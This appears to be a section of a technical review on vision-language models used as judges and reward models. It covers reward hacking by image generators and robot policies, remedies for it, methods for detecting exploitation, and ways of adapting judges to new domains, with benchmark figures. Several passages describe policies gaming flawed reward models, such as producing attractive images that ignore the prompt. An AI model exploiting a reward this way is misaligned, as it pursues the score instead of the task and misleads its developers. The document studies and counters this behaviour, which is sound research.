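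Reward models may favor attractive pictures over ones that match the prompt because the two pictures in a training pair usually differ in both attractiveness and content, so the model can often predict the choice from attractiveness alone. For example, a generator trained with the HPSv3 reward model produced a photorealistic portrait on a black background when asked for a flat logo on a white one.

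If the reward model overrates an output because it has generalised badly, but the judge can recognise the fault, new labels from the judge on the policy's latest outputs will correct the reward model. RL-VLM-F collects such labels throughout training. If the judge itself makes the mistake, only labels from people or a measurement from the simulator can correct it.

### Remedies and their limits

Su and colleagues added training pairs that show one image with two descriptions, such as "a black mug with red liquid" and "a red mug with black liquid". Let the reward for image $x$ and description $c$ be $a(x)+m(x,c)$, where $a$ is the image's general appeal and $m$ is how well the description fits. The difference between the two rewards is then

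$$[a(x)+m(x,c_1)]-[a(x)+m(x,c_2)]=m(x,c_1)-m(x,c_2)$$

The appeal cancels out, so the reward model has to compare the image with the text. A 2-billion-parameter model trained on data that included about a quarter of these pairs predicted people's choices almost as well as HPSv3 (66.3%). When it picked the best of 50 pictures from one generator, 64.5% of its picks met the prompt's requirements for objects, colours, counts and positions, compared with 62.4% for the next-best reward model. Generators trained with it also did better on this test than those trained with the other reward models.

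Another option is to add a separate reward for a known fault. Hong and colleagues tuned a VLM's prompt on about 200 images to detect distorted objects, and the VLM was right on 80% of the 202 pairs. Adding this reward to HPS raised realism from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. Such a reward only guards against faults that a developer has already noticed.

*Pref-GRPO* traces the problem to the training formula instead. The usual method scores several pictures for one prompt, subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. Scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do scores of 0.500, 0.502, 0.504 and 0.506. Tiny differences therefore affect training as much as large ones. The paper proposes replacing each score with the share of comparisons the picture wins.

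This improved how well pictures matched their prompts, but the explanation is incomplete. If the comparisons are consistent, four pictures win none, one third, two thirds and all of their comparisons, and the same formula turns these shares into the same four numbers. Comparisons probably help because they order close pictures more accurately than scores do.

Developers can also penalise a policy for moving too far from its starting point. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) found that the penalty delayed exploitation in a generator that had begun adding people to pictures and drifting towards animation. The delay is useful if the developer stops training in time. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) kept the VLM unchanged instead of training it to output a single score. Its video generator stayed better than the original throughout training, while one trained on the reward model VideoAlign improved and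 then declined.

For robots, Gumbsch and colleagues had a second VLM rewrite the judge's instruction until the judge stopped approving unfinished clips from a few demonstrations. On the can task, wrong approvals fell from 26.1% to zero, but the judge recognized only 68.8% of finished attempts, down from 100%. These figures come from the demonstrations used to choose the wording, so they don't show how the judge handles new failures. The training results are better evidence, since a real robot learned to put a lid on a pot about as well with this judge as with a hand-written success check.

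To detect exploitation during training, a developer needs a measure that the policy isn't being trained to raise. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) take the answers that earn more reward than the original model's and measure what share of them a stronger VLM considers exploitative. In several experiments, exploitative answers were more common in this group than among all answers, so the gains in reward came disproportionately from them.

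They also report that using a VLM to check visual evidence reduced exploitation, while checking for keywords increased it. But they tested the keyword check on safety questions and the VLM check on charts. The same VLM also served as their evaluator, so it may miss the same errors in evaluation that it missed in training. For preference labels, a safer check is to have people regularly compare the current policy's highest-scoring outputs with earlier ones, without seeing the scores.

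## Adapting a judge to a new domain

Replacing a judge with a newer model sometimes works better than adapting it. In the medical test by Ding and colleagues, switching to a newer general model of the same size helped more than training an older model on medical questions. If no available model is good enough, a developer can change the prompts, combine several models or retrain the judge. These methods need anywhere from a few dozen labelled pairs to hundreds of thousands. Most of the evidence for them is limited because researchers usually measure the gain on material much like the data they used to adapt the judge.

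### Weighting prompts by the image

A judge's choices can change with the wording of its prompt, so averaging its probabilities over several prompts often helps. Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, also let the weight of each prompt depend on the image. Their judge is GPT-4o, which they leave unchanged, and it compares generated pictures. All the prompts ask for the same comparison, but some give the judge a role, such as photographer or landscape artist. The method has four steps:

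1. An image encoder computes embeddings of a few thousand unlabelled pictures, and a clustering program uses them to sort the pictures into similar groups.
2. GPT-4o judges 5 to 50 labelled pairs with every prompt.
3. For each group, the method gives more weight to prompts that assigned a high probability to people's choices. Another term in its formula rewards spreading the weight, so that one lucky prompt doesn't take over.
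4. For a new pair, the method averages the answers to all the prompts, using the weights of the groups that the pictures most resemble.

If $x$ is the new pair, $y$ a possible choice, $z$ a group and $a$ a prompt with weight $w_{z,a}$, the result is

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_z P(z\mid x)\sum_a w_{z,a}\,P(y\mid x,a)$$

Suppose a pair belongs 80% to a group of photographs and 20% to a group of drawings. The photographer prompt has a weight of 0.7 for photographs and 0.2 for drawings, so its overall weight is 0.60. If this prompt gives candidate A a probability of 0.9 and the only other prompt gives A 0.6, the combined probability is 0.78.

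With ten prompts and 20 labelled pairs, the method was right on 82.0% of pairs from HPSv2, a collection of people's choices between generated pictures. A plain average of the ten prompts was right on 80.4%, and one randomly chosen prompt on 66.7%. But the single prompt that did best on the 20 labelled pairs was right on 81.2%, with a tenth of the calls. The method's main benefit is better calibration, which matters to a developer who wants to filter labels by confidence. Its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9.1 points, compared with 14.2 for the plain average and 11.4 for an older method that uses the same weights for every image.

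It is less certain that matching prompts to images causes the improvement. Results were almost the same with four groups as with 64. The term that spreads the weight is also counted once per labelled pair in the published formula, but once in total in the older method. Part of the gain may therefore come from more even weights.

The labelled and test pairs both came from HPSv2. In another experiment, Slyman and colleagues learned the weights from pairs in which one picture was deliberately degraded, then tested them on pairs of pictures of people in which neither should win, so the ideal confidence was 50%. The learned weights gave 70.5% and equal weights gave 65.6%, so equal weights were closer to the ideal when the test pairs differed from the labelled ones.

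### Panels of judges

A panel of judges can cancel out errors if its members are good and make different mistakes. If three judges are each right on 80% of pairs and err independently, their majority is right on about 90%. If one is right on 85% and the other two on 60%, the majority is right on only 77%, which is worse than the best judge alone.

*Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) reports such a loss with a different kind of panel. GPT-4o read several weaker models' reviews of an answer about a video, then rated the answer from 1 to 5. The reference ratings came from text-only models that were given a correct answer and debated until they agreed. Across 11 kinds of question, GPT-4o's agreement with the reference averaged 0.41 on its own and 0.23 with the panel, measured by weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. One panel member, Video-LLaVA,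 contributed almost no information. In a second dataset, it gave 3,917 of 4,000 answers a 4.

Liu and Zhang then kept only the more reliable members for each kind of question and concluded that this didn't help substantially, but their figures are more encouraging. For five of the 11 kinds, the selected and full panels have results identical to the last digit, so the selection may not have changed anything there. For the other six, agreement rose from 0.31 to 0.42, close to the 0.47 that GPT-4o reached alone. Dropping weak members removed most of the harm, but the panel still did no better than its best member. The reference may also favour GPT-4o, which took part in the debates, and no people rated the answers.

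Panels of strong judges look more promising. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that compare a radiology report with a reference report, without seeing the scan. Combining scores from GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash improved the correlation with experts by up to 9.9%. One version took a plain average of the scores, and another learned how to weight them from 500 labelled reports in the same dataset as the test. Neither version can correct a mistake that all three models make.

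### Adding reports from specialist models

If a judge misses visual details, a developer can have other models measure them and add the results to the prompt. *Vision Language Models Learn to Assess Images with Specialists* (Do, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoRater, which uses up to six specialist models. They list the objects in a picture, describe its appearance, find distortions, score its technical quality, and measure how well an edit preserves a face or the whole scene. The judge chooses after reading these reports alongside the pictures.

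The basic version uses GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and existing models as the specialists, with no further training. For a separate version, Do and colleagues trained the judge, InternVL3-8B, but not the specialists. A larger model used people's preferences and the specialists' reports to write 55,000 explanations of why people had chosen as they did. InternVL3-8B then learned to produce the explanation and the choice. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge agreed with people, without specialists and with all the specialists that apply to the task.

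| Judge | Photo edits, alone | Photo edits, with specialists | Generated pictures, alone | Generated pictures, with specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.4 | 66.7 | 57.7 | 58.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.2 | 74.6 | 61.8 | 60.8 |
| InternVL3-8B, trained for the "with" columns | 49.6 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 60.5 |

The specialists made little difference to how often the untrained judges chose correctly between two candidates. On 444 pairs of photo edits, GPT-4o made ten more correct choices with the specialists, and Gemini made 16 fewer. Scores for single candidates improved much more. On one set of generated pictures, the correlation between GPT-4o's scores and people's rose from 0.72 to 0.80. Do and colleagues suggest that the specialists help less with pairs because none of them compares two candidates directly.

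More reports can also make a judgment worse. In one pair of edited images, GPT-4o failed to identify which one kept the person's face intact. It chose correctly when given a face-similarity score, but chose incorrectly again when it also received the other reports. A developer should therefore add specialists one at a time and keep only those that improve the judge's agreement with labelled pairs.

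The photo edits partly test the judge on new material, because the training data lacked realistic photo editing. Training without specialists raised InternVL3-8B's agreement from 49.6% to 54.3%, and adding specialists raised it to 58.6%. The trained judge still did worse than GPT-4o without any help.

Specialist models can also be unreliable outside their domain. Q-SiT, which scores image quality, had a correlation of 0.85 with human ratings on one set of generated images and 0.34 on another. An object detector trained on colour photographs may fail on infrared frames of a drawer, where it would be most useful to the judge.

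### Training a judge without new human labels

LLaVA-Critic was an early open VLM trained specifically to judge, using evaluations by GPT-4o. Training on a larger model's evaluations is cheap, but the new judge learns that model's mistakes along with its good judgments. LLaVA-Critic has also since been overtaken by a newer general model of similar size. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-Critic scored 50.7% on VL-RewardBench and 64.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, while Qwen3-VL-8B scored 51.7% and 73.5%.

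*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* uses neither human preferences nor a larger teacher model. A single model, Llama-3.2-11B, generates pairs of answers in which one should be better than the other. If a question has a short answer, the model answers it 16 times. When at least five of those answers agree, the most common one is used as the preferred answer and a different one as the rejected answer. For captions and other long answers, the model writes an answer and then falsifies details in it, such as by changing downtown skyscrapers to suburban houses.

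The model then judges each pair in both orders. The program keeps the model's written reasoning only if the model chose the intended candidate both times, trains the model on that reasoning, and repeats the process. Over four rounds, the share of judgments that passed this filter rose from 19% to 43%.

Since the method needs only images and questions, a developer could run it on angiograms without hiring a doctor. But it assumes that the model's most common answer is usually right. If the model misreads an angiogram in the same way 12 times out of 16, the misreading becomes the preferred answer and training reinforces it. Falsifying details is safer, as long as the original answer was mostly correct.

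The gains were uneven even on ordinary photographs. Accuracy rose from 54% to 64% on one source of pairs, but fell from 58% to 52% on NoCaps, a set of captions for photographs with a wider variety of objects. The paper suggests these photographs differ too much from the training images. Safety judgments barely improved, probably because none of the synthetic pairs contained harmful answers.

### Reinforcement learning on several judging tasks

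The usual way to train a judge is supervised fine-tuning, which makes a model more likely to reproduce the answers in its training examples. In reinforcement learning, the judge instead writes its reasoning and a verdict several times for each example. Attempts with the right verdict earn a reward, and training makes them more likely.

*Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wu, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on six tasks, using Qwen3-VL-30B and about 33,500 labelled training examples. The tasks cover safety, three aspects of image quality, and whether a picture matches its description. Each example showed one image and required a yes or no answer. The scores below are F1 scores from 0 to 100, with yes and no weighted equally.

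| Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six training tasks | 67.3 | 79.9 | 79.7 |
| New format: which picture is safer | 73.1 | 49.4 | 82.2 |
| New format: which picture matches the text | 59.4 | 55.8 | 60.6 |

The fine-tuned judge and the judge trained by reinforcement learning (MT-RL-Judge) were equally good at the tasks they had trained for. When comparing two pictures, the fine-tuned judge did worse than the untrained model, while MT-RL-Judge did better. A developer who tested only on held-out yes-or-no questions would have seen no difference between the two judges and might have chosen the fine-tuned one, which is worse at labeling pairs.

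The cause may not be reinforcement learning itself, because MT-RL-Judge also learned to write its reasoning first, while the fine-tuned judge seems to have learned only the label. The test changes the format but not the subject, since Wu and colleagues had trained both judges on safety and on matching pictures to text, so it doesn't show that either method would help with a new kind of image. Including some pairs in the training data would be a simple precaution with any method.

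### Generating wrong arguments by search

Questions with known answers can supply another kind of synthetic pair. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible sequences of steps. A small VLM starts to solve a problem about an image, and the program samples several continuations from each step. It keeps both long and short arguments that reach the right answer, and does the same for arguments that reach a wrong one. It then pairs right arguments with wrong ones in every combination of length, so a judge can't succeed by always choosing the longer argument.

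M-Judger is a set of several judges trained on 13,000 of these pairs and about 142,000 from existing datasets. The accompanying test, M-JudgeBench, has 3,712 pairs of three kinds. Some contain two arguments of similar length, others contain a long one and a short one, and the rest include an argument with flawed reasoning but the right final answer.

In about a quarter of the pairs, the better candidate is a correct answer with no reasoning, and the other is a full argument for a wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct answer in 23% of these pairs and Qwen3-VL-8B in only 3%. Chen and colleagues treat this as bias towards length, but the judges may have chosen the long answer because they judged it correct, since these questions came from cases where no sampled model had produced a correct argument.

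The best M-Judger, trained from Qwen3-VL-8B with reinforcement learning, raised accuracy on M-JudgeBench from 50.8% to 62.4%. About three quarters of the extra correct choices came from pairs of answers with unequal lengths, the contrast the search data was designed to teach. This is useful to a developer whose judge wrongly prefers long, confident answers. It is weaker evidence that judgment improved in general, especially since the problems are mostly exam questions and mathematics.

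### Learning from text preferences

People have labelled far more pairs of text answers than pairs involving images. MSRL, the method that Wang, Huo and colleagues introduce, uses this supply to train a judge in stages:

1. The judge, InternVL3.5-8B, learns from 40,000 text comparisons with explanations. It then trains by reinforcement learning on 400,000 text preferences, while the parts that process images stay fixed.
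2. It trains on 20,000 preferences about images and videos, with captions in place of the visual material. It then learns to reach the same verdicts from the images themselves.
3. It trains by reinforcement learning on 20,000 preferences with the original images and videos.

With all its training stages, the model scored 75.9% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 66.6% when trained only on the multimodal preferences. Its score fell to 68.8% without the text stage, but only to 72.6% without the final stage. The caption stage also uses people's preferences about images, so the 72.6% score doesn't show that text alone is nearly enough.

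The gains from text were also largest where the image probably matters least. Accuracy was 18 points higher than with ordinary training on the multimodal data for general requests, but less than 4 points higher for pairs that test for false claims about an image. This would be expected if text preferences teach a judge to compare answers but not to interpret images. A caption can't make up for this if it omits the detail needed to choose between the answers.

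### Two benchmarks, two sizes of gain

The next table compares three of these judges with the models they started from. Each row uses one research group's own tests.

| Judge | VL-RewardBench, before | After | Multimodal RewardBench, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-trained Llama-3.2-11B | 38.3 | 53.8 | 49.9 | 53.9 |
| M-Judger, from Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.9 | 80.8 | 65.7 | 65.5 |
| MSRL, from InternVL3.5-8B | 52.7 | 75.9 | 75.8 | 80.5 |

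The gains on VL-RewardBench range from 15 to 23 points, but none on Multimodal RewardBench exceeds 5. This is probably because VL-RewardBench consists mostly of pairs that small VLMs got wrong, so similar models start with low scores and can improve a lot when training corrects the errors they share. The smaller gains on Multimodal RewardBench better indicate how much training helps on ordinary pairs.

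For M-Judger, most of the gain on VL-RewardBench came from the existing datasets, which alone raised the score to 77.2%. The benchmark also draws on some of these datasets, although Chen and colleagues removed the overlapping questions. The self-trained judge may look slightly better than it is, because its developers used scores on the same two benchmarks to decide when to stop training.

Scores from different rows aren't comparable. Qwen3-VL-8B without extra training scored 63.9% on VL-RewardBench in one group's tests and 51.7% in another's, a gap as large as some of the reported gains. Differences in prompts or in how the groups averaged the categories could explain the gap. A developer comparing published judges should run them all on the same pairs with the same settings.

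### Why gains can stay within one domain

In radiology, a judge can adapt well to one set of reports and still do poorly on others. Bologna and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on fewer than 1,500 reports scored by experts, which improved its correlation with experts by up to 25% and made it 37 times faster. They measured these gains on other reports from the same dataset. Earlier judges of this kind, mostly trained on chest X-ray reports, tended to perform worse on other types of scan and other parts of the body.

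Prompts can be just as specialised. FineRadScore and CRIMSON, two methods that had done well on a benchmark of 50 chest X-ray reports, did worse than a simpler prompt on two larger datasets. Bologna and colleagues also found that the best prompt depended on what the experts had recorded. In RadEval, experts counted the errors in each report, and ranking reports by the number of errors GPT-4.1 mini found matched the experts' order about 78% of the time, ignoring ties. In RaTE-Eval, experts gave an overall score, and ranking by error count matched their order only about 60% of the time, while asking GPT-4.1 mini for an overall score matched it about 72% of the time. The datasets also cover different scans, but the contrast suggests that some apparent failures of transfer come from a change in what the experts record, which a new prompt can fix.

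Improving a model's understanding of the material may not make it a better judge. Liu and Zhang found that models that understood videos better were generally better judges of answers about them. But when they fine-tuned Video-LLaVA to improve its understanding, its agreement with the reference rose only slightly, and it still gave mostly high ratings. A model that gives nearly every answer a 4 also needs to learn how to use the rating scale. This result comes from only one small, old model, so stronger ones may respond better.

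The most systematic test of transfer uses text. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained a small reward model on human preferences, then used its labels to train a larger one. This resembles training a VLM judge on another model's choices. Both models were tested on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on other datasets about the same quality, such as harmlessness. Comparing the two models on each dataset accounts for some datasets being harder than others.

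In one case, the larger model beat its teacher by 1.5 points on the original dataset but by only 0.5 on another. In a second case, it improved on its own dataset but did slightly worse than its teacher on a new one. A different training method had the opposite effect, raising the score on an unseen dataset by about 10 points but lowering it by almost 16 on the training dataset. A judge's score in its training domain is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do elsewhere.

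Le and colleagues suspect that training replaces broadly useful features with ones that only suit the original dataset. Their remedy, ANCHOR, penalises the model for moving too far from its original state:

$$\text{loss}=\text{preference loss}+\lambda\cdot\frac{\lVert h-h_{\text{original}}\rVert^2}{d}$$

Here $h$ is the list of $d$ numbers the model uses to represent a word of the answer, and $h_{\text{original}}$ is the same list before training. The penalty is averaged over the words in both answers, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. In one case, the penalty raised the gain on an unseen dataset from 0.6 to 4.4 points. In another, the model improved on its own dataset but did 2.6 points worse than its teacher on a new one. None of these studies tested the penalty on a VLM judge, but it would be easy to test.

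### Choosing a method

Developers should set aside expert labels for testing an adapted judge before using any to train it. Suppose a new prompt corrects 10% of a judge's labels and introduces errors in another 5%. Accuracy rises by five points, but with a test set of 200 pairs, the 95% margin of error for that difference is 5.3 points, so the test can't rule out zero improvement. With 400 pairs, the margin is 3.8 points. A developer with fewer than 200 expert labels should therefore use nearly all of them for testing and make only changes that need no training, such as revising the prompt.

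The next step depends on what is wrong with the judge. The numbers of labels below are rough guides.

| Expert labels | It misses details | It lacks knowledge | It applies the wrong standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 | Closer view, or another model | Facts in the prompt, or another model | The rule in the prompt |
| A few hundred | Specialist models, or training on pairs with known errors | Comparison of several models, or a panel of strong ones | Prompts that ask for what the experts record |
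| Thousands | Training on expert labels and synthetic pairs | Training on expert labels | Training on pairs where criteria conflict |

Missing details is the easiest fault to fix by training, because a developer can often make the training pairs without experts. A simulator can render thousands of images of drawers and record how far each is open. For medical images, experts can verify a few hundred answers, and a program can insert several different errors into each. The judge will learn only the kinds of error the developer inserts, so the check set should contain naturally occurring errors. If the judge detects the details but still prefers the fuller answer, BIRCH's corrected reference answer is worth trying before any training.

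It is harder to supply knowledge the judge lacks, unless it is a single fact that fits in the prompt. Self-training is a poor choice here because the preference pairs the model generates would reflect the same gaps in its knowledge. If no available model knows the subject, expert labels are the only dependable source of that knowledge, and the judge may never learn enough from them to justify their cost.

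A judge that applies the wrong standard can often be corrected without training. The workshop can put its ten-centimetre rule in the prompt, then test the judge on pairs where that rule and the usual preference for a wider opening lead to different choices. When experts can't put their standard into words, the judge has to learn it from their choices. Labels from a larger model, text preferences and most synthetic pairs would only reinforce the old standard. VisionQ-Judge failed to use the criterion, which suggests that the training data should also include pairs whose label changes with the criterion.

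Before training on thousands of labels, a developer should set aside two test sets: a random sample and all the data from one source. With recordings from five robots, the developer would train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat this with a different robot left out. If the judge improves on the random sample but not on the robot left out, it has adapted only to the robots in its training data, and each new robot will need its own labels.
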